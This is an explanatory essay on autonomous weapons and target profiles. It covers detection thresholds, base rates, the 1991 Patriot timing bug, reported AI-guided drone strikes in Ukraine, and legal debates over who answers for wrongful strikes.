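# Strikes triggered by detection patterns: how weapon software can hide wrongful targeting decisions, and who answers for them

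## How a machine turns a detection into a strike

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A sensor measures something in the surroundings, a mechanism or computer compares the measurement with a stored pattern, and the weapon fires when the two match. For decades, armed forces have used such weapons, including landmines, naval mines and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Recent reports from the war in Ukraine also describe small autonomous drones that carry a camera and image-recognition software.

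When a weapon strikes on detecting a pattern, nobody reviews the individual case first. People decide beforehand whom or what to attack, when they choose the pattern, the training examples and the settings. If they choose badly, or choose a target the law forbids, the weapon can carry out their choice without malfunctioning. People disagree about whether code hides a wrongful choice or preserves it for investigators to read, and about who should answer for the resulting deaths.

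### From sensor to force

Richard Moyes described the common mechanism in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He calls it the sensor-analysis-force process. Sensors produce data about the outside world, a machine analyses the data, and if the result meets certain conditions, the weapon applies force at a particular time and place. No person intervenes between the first stage and the last. The process runs within what Moyes calls an envelope of time and space, meaning the area the weapon covers and the period it stays active. The parts can be separate, so a radar can send data to a launcher somewhere else.

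With guns, artillery shells and ordinary aircraft bombs, a commander instead judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain time and sends force there. The intelligence may be faulty, the shell may fall short, and a computer may do the aiming, but a person has decided where and when force should land. Anything with a location can be the target, and nobody has to describe it to a machine. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when".

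The user of a weapon that runs the sensor-analysis-force process chooses a kind of object, such as a ship or a tank, and the sensor readings determine where and when the explosion happens. Armies value this because they can strike an object without knowing where it is or whether it will turn up. But somebody has to describe that kind of object by features a sensor can measure.

### What falls within a target profile

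That description is the target profile, the stored set of sensor conditions under which the weapon applies force. It relies on proxies, measurable features that stand in for the intended target.

A pressure-activated anti-personnel mine carries out the whole process without a computer. A plate or similar surface acts as the sensor, a spring does the analysis by compressing, and the explosive supplies the force. In Moyes's example, the target profile is "weight greater than 10kg". The soldier who lays the mine intends it for enemy soldiers, but anything over that weight can set it off, including friendly soldiers, soldiers who have surrendered, farmers, most children over the age of two, cattle and cars. When the mine kills a child, the spring has worked as its makers intended, and the fault lies in using weight to stand for "enemy soldier".

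Anti-vehicle mines differ from anti-personnel mines mainly in the weight that triggers them. Moyes used 150 kg as an illustration in 2019, but in *Target profiles and labels*, an Article 36 podcast (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), he put the usual figure at "maybe 30, 50 kilograms or more". An adult on foot can match a 50 kg profile meant for trucks. Governments have argued over this boundary for years in talks about anti-vehicle mines with "sensitive fuzes", so the idea of attaching a legal rule to a target profile has a precedent.

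Other sensors allow narrower descriptions. Some anti-armour munitions detect a heat shape, the pattern of warmth that a vehicle's engine gives off. If the profile covers vehicle engines in general, it matches every civilian lorry with a warm engine as well as the armoured vehicles the commander wants to hit. Moyes points out that for a weapon that strikes once, the chance of hitting an intended target then depends on what share of the matching vehicles in the area are armoured. If four armoured vehicles and sixteen lorries match, and each is equally likely to be hit, the chance is one in five.

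Some torpedoes identify targets by sound. A profile built on the acoustic signature of one enemy ship may fit almost nothing else in the sea, which makes it about as precise as a target profile gets. Missile defences use radar signatures, often together with speed and direction, so the profile amounts to "an object of this kind, moving this fast, towards us". Airliners have matched this profile, and Minor recalls in the podcast that missile-defence systems have fired on civilian aircraft in error, even though crews normally switch such systems on for short periods and in tightly controlled conditions. Some loitering munitions circle over an area until a certain radar signature appears and then dive on it. They stay active for longer, which gives more time for things that nobody considered when making the profile to enter the area.

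A false positive is something that fits the conditions but is not a lawful or intended target, such as an airliner that matches a missile profile. A false negative is an intended target that the software fails to match, such as a tank whose engine has gone cold. Designers trade one error against the other, because a very narrow profile misses real targets whose signals differ slightly from the stored pattern, while a crude one also matches bystanders. Moyes concludes that users of crude profiles have to control the surroundings more strictly, by limiting the area and the time or by keeping civilians out.

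### What the law asks of the person who activates it

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. A November 2026 explainer from the Turkish outlet Anews lists the most relevant duties. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take feasible steps to protect civilians, including verifying the target.

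States broadly agree that these duties bind people and that a machine cannot fulfil them. A gunner can look before firing, but a commander using a target profile has to judge before activation, from what he or she knows about the profile and the area. Moyes therefore thinks it "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to claim not to have known that civilian vehicles fell within the profile.

One proposed remedy is a second profile that identifies what to spare, for example by a medical emblem near a vehicle's heat shape. Moyes is sceptical because the law presumes that a person or object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A weapon that holds fire only when it detects a listed sign of protection reverses that presumption, and could strike an ambulance whose markings are covered in mud. He allows that the idea could work in simpler settings, such as a ship's missile defence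 that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

### Written rules and learned detectors

Engineers can make a target profile in two ways. The first is to write the condition down, such as "heavier than 10 kg" or "faster than a set speed and approaching". Anyone with access to the settings can read such a rule and ask what else weighs more than 10 kg.

Developers can also have a computer derive the condition from examples. In this method, called machine learning, they feed a program thousands of labelled images of, say, military trucks, and the program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until it sorts the images correctly. The resulting detector copes with angles and lighting that no rule-writer would have listed, but it contains no explicit description of what a truck looks like. Moyes warned in 2019 that people may be unable to find out which features trigger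 recognition, and that false positives may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice. It is much harder for a commander to reason about what else such a detector will classify as a truck than about what else weighs 10 kg.

Moyes's November 2019 policy note for Article 36 therefore proposes a ban on machine-learned profiles where commanders do not know the actual conditions that trigger the weapon. But this objection applies to only part of the decision, because developers who train a detector still choose its categories, and a list of categories is as easy to read as a weight limit.

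### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Some governments call mines and missile defences "automatic" and reserve "autonomous" for more advanced, less predictable systems. Moyes does not use this distinction because both kinds of weapon run the same process, though he accepts that differences in predictability matter. He also suspects that some states worry that new rules would apply to weapons they already own.

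Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the competing definitions into a standard view and a demanding view. On the standard view, which the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross share, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Demanding definitions add conditions, such as the ability to change one's own internal rules. In 2017, Britain's Ministry of Defence used a demanding definition, describing autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition seems made to support that denial. The ministry has since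 softened the wording. They also criticise the standard view because it could group a missile-armed drone with a chatbot that posts to social media, and they would use an amended version of it only as a base for narrower definitions.

The broad definition is more useful for judging who decided on a strike, because a spring-loaded mine and a drone with a neural network both move the decision to an earlier moment. Treaty negotiators have their own reasons for using a different definition.

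A second set of labels describes the operator's role. In American usage, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, "on the loop" if the operator can watch and halt it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no further intervention. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that these are not agreed legal categories. The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" can be met without a person in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it can be enough for a human to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

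### Weapons in service in 2025 and 2026

The evidence is firmest for the oldest types. Moyes lists landmines, naval mines, certain guided missiles, missile-defence systems and sensor-fuzed anti-armour munitions as existing weapons that fire when they detect a match, and Lundgren and Wood note that several such classes have been around for decades. Both works describe classes of weapons rather than specific models. They show that armed forces hold weapons able to fire without human approval, but they don't show how often crews let a given missile battery do so and how often they make the final decision themselves.

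Official statements add little. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, states that senior defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The defence department's directive on these weapons excludes mines, one of the plainest examples. Congress has ordered annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

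The common form of automation in Ukraine does not meet the definition. An operator finds a target and marks it in the camera image, and software steers the drone through the last seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Both sides routinely use this "last-mile" guidance, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, and that a human decides whether to use the technology. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that systems now on the battlefield largely keep a person in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The same article describes a case closer to the definition. Ukraine said that in its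 June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, some drones that had lost their signal continued along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets.

The best-documented report of a drone going further is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation of an attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators sent a small Molniya drone towards a particular petrol station. Near the station, according to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, the onboard software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

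The investigators have good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, which had no antennas for an operator's signal and emitted no radio traffic. This is weaker evidence that software picked the target, because a drone that flies to programmed coordinates needs no operator either. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two recovered drones carried its Jetson Orin minicomputer, a cheap consumer product, but this does not show what software ran on it. The claim that the drones chose their own targets therefore rests mostly on the unencrypted code, in which Ukrainian specialists say they found the types of object the drone had been trained to attack. Kramer reports no independent examination of that code. *NYT* (2026), the Russian news site Meduza's summary of the investigation, also points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the Times article.

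If the account is right, people had picked the petrol station and trained the detector on propane tanks, leaving the software a narrow choice. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at recruitment centres and at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, which are civilian objects unless they serve a military purpose. The three deaths resulted from a failure to clear a building, not from a false match. But people had decided to attack a petrol station before launch and, according to the Ukrainian account, part of that decision could be read in the code.

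Other claims are less well supported. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates combat use of another Russian drone, the V2U, to February 2025 and mentions months of self-targeting trials, but does not show that any particular V2U strike happened without a human choosing the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that his country tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

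Drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described an earlier Ukrainian test, near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said that ten quadcopters went to the front in a "Terminator Mode" in which they would attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones flew over afterwards, and that observers concluded from what these showed that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody has published footage of the strikes themselves, and a manufacturer has an interest in claiming that they happened. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed two months after the story broke.

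## Where the targeting decision sits in the software

According to the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack, people made most of the targeting decision before launch. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that target selection generally works this way. Sari describes it as a process that narrows a large pool of candidates in stages. People complete the earlier stages before launch, and a weapon that "selects its own targets" carries out only the last few.

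### Selection as a staged narrowing

Sari bases his model on NATO's procedure for planned attacks. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, decides which sets of targets planners may consider. The commander issues guidance, including which things and kinds of things to put on a no-strike list. Analysts then look for candidates and describe them, and other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. A validation review determines whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. The commander approves a ranked list of the remaining candidates. Before attacking, the crew must confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list, a step called positive identification. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff apply the same filters faster and less formally.

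According to Sari, no existing system automates this whole sequence. He thinks automating it is unrealistic for a weapon in flight, which has far less computing power and information than a headquarters. Such a weapon can, however, search an area for members of a category that people have already chosen.

His first example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, people decide that hostile radars are a lawful category of target, assemble a library of their signals, choose the area and set how closely a signal must match. The Harpy then flies to the area, compares the signals it detects with the library and dives at the source of one that matches.

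The software does more in the second example. The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition, and in its standard use the pilot picks a target type and assigns a particular target to each weapon. In Sari's thought experiment, such a weapon instead searches an area for two categories of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, whose positions nobody knows. People would still approve the categories, build the profiles, and set the required certainty and the order of priority. The software would find, classify and rank individual vehicles and choose among them. Both examples rely on manufacturers' descriptions. They show how people and software can divide the work, but not how any air force has divided it in combat.

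The division matters legally because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari splits this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the legal character of the target, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the right one. Before launching a Harpy, the operator completes only the legal part. Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying at activation, because there is no particular object to verify yet. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that legal judgements belong to people, who must therefore make them at activation for every strike the weapon could carry out. The two positions differ on how much verification a machine may complete, but under both, people decide beforehand what kind of thing the weapon may attack.

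### Six places where people decide beforehand

Choosing a proxy means deciding what evidence is enough to treat something as a target, and who runs the risk of being mistaken for one. Designers usually make this choice to meet a requirement from the armed force buying the weapon, and the commander inherits it. The Harpy's proxy closely matches its target category, because emitting hostile radar signals is what puts an object in that category. A detector like the SPICE-250's relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends, as Sari notes, on how well the two correlate.

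Proxies for people are far less precise. In his paper for Article 36, Moyes recalls that the way the US recorded drone-strike casualties led to the suggestion that officials could assume "military-age" men to be combatants. He asks what would stop someone from using the same marker to select targets. The US Defense Department's law of war manual, which Sari cites, states that being a male of military age is not a sufficient basis for attack. The University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), an article about Taylor Kate Woodcock's doctoral research, gives the example of a middle-aged man on a road, whom AI is more likely to identify as a target than a woman on the same road. This can happen even if nobody writes "male" into the software, because a model trained on labelled examples of fighters who are mostly men can learn features associated with being a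 man.

The people who label those examples, usually analysts and engineers, decide one image at a time whose account of past events counts as true. Yasmin Afina's doctoral thesis at Essex, *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), cites a report that Project Maven, an American programme for recognising objects in surveillance imagery, needed over 100,000 hand-labelled images for each kind of object. Labellers make mistakes, and they also disagree. Afina compares them to doctors who read the same scan and reach different diagnoses.

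Whether a target was a military objective or a civilian building may be harder to check afterwards than whether it was a tank or a lorry, as Afina shows with a strike from May 2021. Israel destroyed the al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza, which housed the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, and stated that Hamas military intelligence was operating there. The journalists replied that they had seen no indication of this in years of working in the building, and Afina notes that Israel had not publicly produced evidence. If Israel trained a targeting system on its record of such strikes, the system would learn the official justification without the objections, unless somebody had recorded them and put them in the data. Afina's training scenario is hypothetical and concerns software that advises people, but a weapon's detector learns from labels in the same way. Testing may not reveal the problem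 either, because if the test labels come from the same source, a detector that reproduces a disputed judgement will be marked correct.

The threshold is the score above which the software treats a detection as a target. Whoever sets it decides how much doubt is acceptable in a strike that may kill someone. Sari assigns this decision to the operator, before launch, though a developer will often have supplied the starting value. Israel's Lavender system, which rated people, also had a threshold.

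Exclusion rules are profiles of things the weapon should spare, and Moyes is sceptical of them. In the general form he gives, the weapon attacks x unless y or z is close by. Commanders and their legal advisers usually choose y and z, and engineers then have to match each to something a sensor can detect. The engineers also need a number for "close by". A radius of 20 metres and a radius of 200 metres can protect very different numbers of people, yet the figure may look like a technical setting that no lawyer needs to see. Moyes points out that exclusions also cause errors, since an object that needs no protection may match one and stop a lawful strike. He also worries that fighters would have a reason to misuse the red cross and red crescent once they learned that these markings stop certain weapons from attacking.

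The broadest exclusion would make the weapon break off its attack whenever it detects any risk to civilians. Sari discusses this as a way to avoid having software weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a judgement that most legal writers think current AI cannot make. Such a weapon would be of little use in many places. Avoiding every risk to civilian property would also be harder than avoiding every risk to people.

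Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when data are missing, and therefore who bears the risk. If a radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy aborts its attack, so the attacker bears the risk. Ukrainian drones reportedly followed the opposite default in June 2025, continuing along a planned route after losing contact, although they had lost the link to their operators rather than sight of a target. Engineers often choose these defaults while making the system robust, and may not think of them as targeting decisions.

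Missing data are most dangerous when combined with an exclusion rule. Suppose a weapon fires unless its camera detects a person nearby. If mud covers the lens, the camera detects nobody, and the software treats the blocked view as an empty street unless someone has written a separate rule for blocked views. Afina uses mud on a sensor to show how ordinary the causes of bad data can be. She also recalls that in 1983 Soviet early-warning satellites signalled an incoming American nuclear attack after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds, although the satellites had no fault. Sari argues that a weapon gives effect to the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence score is too low. That works only if designers ensure that missing information lowers the score.

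Finally, a crew loads settings for each mission, such as the area, the period, the active profiles and the order of priority. Through these settings, commanders and operators decide whether a profile that was acceptable elsewhere is acceptable in this place today. Crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, instruct the software to intercept certain types of object, such as aircraft, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress. The maker of the SPICE-250 bomb leaves it to the user's policy and rules of engagement whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another one. The operator of such a weapon can therefore change how much of the target selection is left to the machine without altering the detector.

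Ranking targets is also a moral decision. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A ranking based only on military value leaves out that danger. Moyes accepts that armed forces may change a weapon's target profiles between missions, provided they have approved the new profiles and the commander understands them. He objects to weapons that revise their own profiles after activation, because the commander's judgement would then be based on conditions that no longer apply.

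Because different people make these six choices, each can assume that someone else has asked the awkward question. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines. Testers try it only on armoured vehicles, find that it works, and tell the commander in good faith that it targets armoured vehicles, without having tested it on a lorry.

### What a firing threshold implies

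Of the six, the threshold is the easiest to analyse, because a little arithmetic turns it into a statement about how bad two kinds of mistake are. Let p be the probability that a detection is a true target. Let A be the cost of a wrongful strike and B the cost of missing a real target, in whatever unit one likes. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pB. Firing costs less on average when

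(1 − p)A < pB, which rearranges to p > A/(A + B).

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a miss, then A/B is 9 and the weapon should fire only above a threshold of 0.9. Conversely, a threshold t implies that A/B is t/(1 − t). At 0.5 the two mistakes count as equally bad, and at 0.99 a wrongful strike counts as 99 times as bad as a miss. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the weight on a wrongful strike by eleven, though the change looks minor on a settings screen.

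This reading depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the scores are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 really are targets. A detector's raw scores may not be calibrated. If only six in ten detections at that score are targets, firing on them makes sense only if a wrongful strike is at most one and a half times as bad as a miss, whatever tradeoff the weapon's users believe they have chosen.

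The derivation also assumes that correct decisions cause no harm. A correct strike on a tank may still kill people standing next to it. If that harm has value C, the threshold rises to A/(A + B − C). With A at 9, B at 1 and C at 0.5, it goes from 0.9 to about 0.95, and once C equals B, no probability is high enough to justify firing. The derivation also uses a single value for A, so it counts mistaken strikes on an empty lorry and a full bus as equally harmful.

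Finally, the formula compares only firing and holding fire, but often somebody could look again. Suppose a second look settles the matter and adds a loss of 0.3 in the same units. With A at 9 and B at 1, looking again then has the lowest expected loss for every probability between 0.3 and about 0.97. At 0.9, where firing and holding are equal under the simple rule, the expected loss from either is three times the loss from checking. Sari reaches a similar result from the law, arguing that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. He adds that the duty may not require this where the delay would destroy the military advantage, which in the arithmetic corresponds to a much larger loss from looking again.

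States do not agree on how certain an attacker must be, and few of them express the standard in a form that anyone could enter as a number. Sari collects their positions:

- The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even if there is "only slight doubt".
- France and Spain require "reasonable certainty".
- The United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief and excludes attacks on "mere speculation".
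- Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial".
- Norway requires that the target be more likely than not a lawful one.

Only the Norwegian standard converts directly into a numerical threshold. "More likely than not" means a probability above 0.5, which by the formula treats a wrongful strike and a miss as equally bad. The Norwegian manual was hardly written with that formula in mind, and it imposes other duties alongside the standard, but a programmer who copied the phrase into a weapon as a threshold would give the two errors equal weight.

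Many people reject trading wrongful strikes against missed targets at any ratio. The Red Cross argues that the status of a person or object depends on context and values and is hard to reduce to a quantitative formula. Another objection is that the rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, however much the attacker would gain. Proportionality does involve weighing, but only when the attack is already aimed at a military objective. It also matters that the army sets the ratio and suffers from missed targets, while bystanders suffer the wrongful strikes.

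These are good reasons not to treat A/(A + B) as a justification for killing anyone, but weaker reasons to leave it out of an examination of a weapon. Any weapon that fires above a threshold will make both kinds of mistake at some rate, and somebody has accepted that rate, even if they picked 0.9 because it was a round number. Sari's own view of the law is also fairly close to the formula. He thinks it is misconceived to look for one fixed standard of certainty, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a misidentification would pose.

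### The same detector in different surroundings

The probability p depends on both the detector and what else is in the area. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly matches 1% of the 980 civilian vehicles produces 19 true matches and about 10 false ones. Roughly a third of its matches are wrong, although "95%" and "1%" both sound reassuring. The results for the same detector with other mixes of vehicles are as follows.

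| Military vehicles among 1,000 | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |

With only two military vehicles, the weapon is about five times as likely to have matched a civilian vehicle as a military one, even though its code and settings have not changed. It still wrongly matches civilian vehicles at the same low rate, but there are so many of them that the false matches outnumber the true ones.

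The table and the threshold formula together show what a commander accepts by letting the weapon fire on every match. With 200 military vehicles, a match is a true target 96% of the time, which clears a threshold of 0.9. With 20, the figure is 66%, and firing makes sense only if the commander considers a wrongful strike less than about twice as bad as a miss. With two, it makes sense only if the commander considers a miss more than five times as bad as a wrongful strike. Few commanders would defend that judgment if asked, but they could act on it by sending the weapon to an area with so few military vehicles.

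The example also shows how calibration fails. If developers had tested this detector on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, about 99% of its matches would have been correct, and a score based on that test would be badly wrong on a road where almost all the traffic is civilian. For nine in ten matches to be correct when only two in 1,000 vehicles are military, the detector could wrongly match only about one civilian vehicle in 4,700, instead of one in 100. Showing that the rate is that low would take a great many test cases.

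Part of the targeting decision therefore lies outside the software, in somebody's estimate of what share of the vehicles on the road are civilian. A developer cannot know this share for every future mission. A commander may know it roughly, but can use it only if somebody has passed on the detector's false-match rate and explained that it is the share of civilian vehicles the detector wrongly matches, not the share of strikes that hit civilians.

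### Bugs, statistical errors and specification errors

Software can cause a weapon to hit the wrong thing, or miss the right one, in three ways. A bug makes the software behave differently from its specification. A statistical error is a wrong match of the kind a detector is expected to make at some rate, as with the ten civilian vehicles above. In a specification error, the software follows its specification exactly but the specification is wrong, and the clearest example is a pressure mine that kills a child.

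On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO traced the failure to a software bug in the way the Patriot's computer kept time. When the radar found an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then checked only that part of the sky, called the range gate, and the system treated an object found there as a confirmed Scud.

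The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To make its prediction, the computer had to convert this count into a number with decimals, but its 24-bit registers, which held the numbers used in calculations, could not store the result precisely. The error grew with the time since the last restart. After eight hours it was 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the range gate by 55 metres. After about 20 hours the shift was 137 metres and the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so the converted time was off by 0.3433 seconds and the range gate by 687 metres.

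Turning the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army had some warning, because Israeli crews recorded their Patriots' performance and reported on 11 February that accuracy fell after eight hours of running. American commanders had not used recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that nobody else ran a Patriot for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO's explanation is well supported, because its staff checked the Army's findings against the programs and the machine instructions that caused the error.

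Dhahran was a false negative, unlike the cases in 2003 when Patriots shot down allied aircraft. Nobody had decided that the radar should look in the wrong place, and correcting the code removed the fault. But the result was so bad only because people had changed how they used the system, as in the vehicle example. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at one location, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia it ran for days against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. Within the original limits, the drift was too small to matter much.

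Programmers can't correct a statistical error in the same way, because there is no faulty line of code to find. They can raise the threshold, which usually means fewer false matches but more misses, or train a better detector. Neither eliminates errors entirely. A specification error may leave no sign of a fault, because the software passes every test of whether it meets its specification. Someone has to change the specification to fix it.

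A single strike can involve more than one of these. Suppose the weapon in the example hits a civilian lorry. Given the detector's 1% rate, this is a statistical error that the developers can show they predicted. But only two in a thousand vehicles in the mission area were military, so most of the weapon's strikes were going to hit civilian vehicles. If the person who set the area knew that proportion, the mistake was the order to use the weapon there.

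## The case that program code hides wrongful decisions

An inquiry into the lorry strike could stop at the detector's 1% error rate and never examine the order that sent the weapon to that road. Critics of these weapons expect this to be the usual outcome, because nobody seems to have chosen the victim. Maya Brehm, a researcher on the law of weapons, opens *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, with a line from the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou. He wrote that when the lethal decision is purely automatic, "the only human agent directly identifiable as the efficient ..." would be the victim. He means that the victim sets off the weapon by walking into the sensor's range.

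Several separate arguments support this view, and some are much better than others.

### Deciding before there is a victim

An officer who approves an ordinary air strike is usually considering a particular building or vehicle and can ask whether it is military. An engineer who sets a weapon's detection threshold has no particular target to assess, and nobody makes a new decision when the weapon later attacks someone. The person who launches the weapon is not in a much better position and in some cases will not know why it attacked a target, according to the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

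Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* calls this argument "temporal accountability collapse". Developers make classification errors during training, years before a strike, and by the time someone dies, the link between the mistake and the death is hard to see. The article credits the phrase to Laurie Blank, a law professor at Emory University, but cites no work in which she uses it. No book, article or opinion piece listed on her Emory law school page has the phrase in its title. Until a text of hers is found that makes the argument, it is better treated as the magazine's own.

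In *The Law of Armed Conflict – in the Dark* (2025), an essay on fighting without satellites and other technology, Blank notes that several states, on joining Additional Protocol I, declared that commanders decide on the information they have at the time. Austria's declaration refers to information "actually available". If a learned detector triggered the strike, this standard could excuse a commander who wasn't told about bad training labels. Britain's declaration is wider, covering information from all sources that is "reasonably available". A commander who could have asked for the detector's false-match rate but didn't would find it harder to rely on that wording.

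Armies decided in advance what to attack long before they had software. A fire plan may schedule guns to shell a crossroads at five the next morning, and a standing order may require sentries to shoot at any car that drives through a checkpoint. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as a further step in a development that includes long-range artillery and strategic bombing, and attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions.

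The comparison shows that an early decision need not be hidden, since an officer signed the fire plan and others can find out who. It works less well for what the person deciding can know. The sentry can still see that there is a family in the car, and the officer can send someone to look at the particular crossroads he has in mind, but the engineer can't look at a road where the weapon will fly in three years' time.

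### Binding a judgment in advance

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, base a legal argument on this difference. They begin with administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. An official who has discretion, meaning the power to decide either way, must consider each case. If he applies a rigid rule without considering the case, he has "fettered" his discretion, and a court may overturn his decision.

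Eliav Lieblich presented the argument to government experts in Geneva in April 2016, in a talk titled *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. He gives two reasons for the principle: considering a person's particular case shows her respect, and it leads to better decisions in the long run because nobody can foresee every complicated situation.

Traditionally none of this applied in war, where states regarded enemy civilians as part of the enemy. Lieblich replies that most wars now set strong states against armed groups in weak or failing ones, so the attacker holds something like governmental power over the people it might kill. He finds a matching duty in Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and reads it as a duty to keep exercising discretion until just before pulling the trigger. A weapon running on a stored profile cannot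 do this, so he concludes that it must not make the final decision to kill. He adds that European data-protection law already gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing, and questions whether states that protect their own citizens this way may subject foreigners to such decisions.

Blank describes a tactic called "shift cold", in which an operator who has already released a guided bomb can still steer it away from the intended point, usually because civilians or friendly troops have unexpectedly appeared there. A weapon that fires when it detects a matching pattern can do something similar only if its designers anticipated the situation and gave the weapon a way to detect it.

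One objection, which Lieblich attributes to Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop*, is that people did exercise discretion earlier, through the judgment of the programmers and of the commander who deploys the weapon. Lieblich answers that the programmers' judgment comes at the wrong time, which is his complaint. He also thinks that commanders who can't predict what the weapon will do have not judged its strikes, while a weapon they can predict exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards.

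The second half of that dilemma is too strong. A simple, predictable weapon can be lawful if its surroundings are simple too, as with a ship's missile defence on an empty sea. Lieblich says that even there some discretion must remain, since the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. That objection is serious for a weapon aimed at people but much weaker for a system that shoots down missiles.

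One of the cases he cites, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, also supports both sides of the argument. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a ministry to refuse grants for any item costing less than £25. Officials could follow a firm rule as long as they would still listen to anyone with something new to say. So administrative law accepts rules made in advance if somebody can hear an objection. There may be no objection to hear during the few minutes that a missile defence is active. But a munition that circles over a town for hours will encounter many situations that call for an exception, and a mine may encounter them for decades.

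The premise that war resembles government also fits recent wars less well. Lieblich expected states to use autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states, and he allows that the older view of war made more sense between equal powers. The best-documented recent reports come from the war between Russia and Ukraine, two states with large armies. The duty of constant care applies there too, but the argument has to rest mostly on that duty, with little support from administrative law.

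### Nobody to doubt or refuse

The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so a soldier may also decline to fire at someone he is allowed to kill. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues that much depends on this human capacity to do more than the law demands. A machine that fires on every match turns the permission into something close to an instruction. This argument would hold even if machines followed the rules better than people do.

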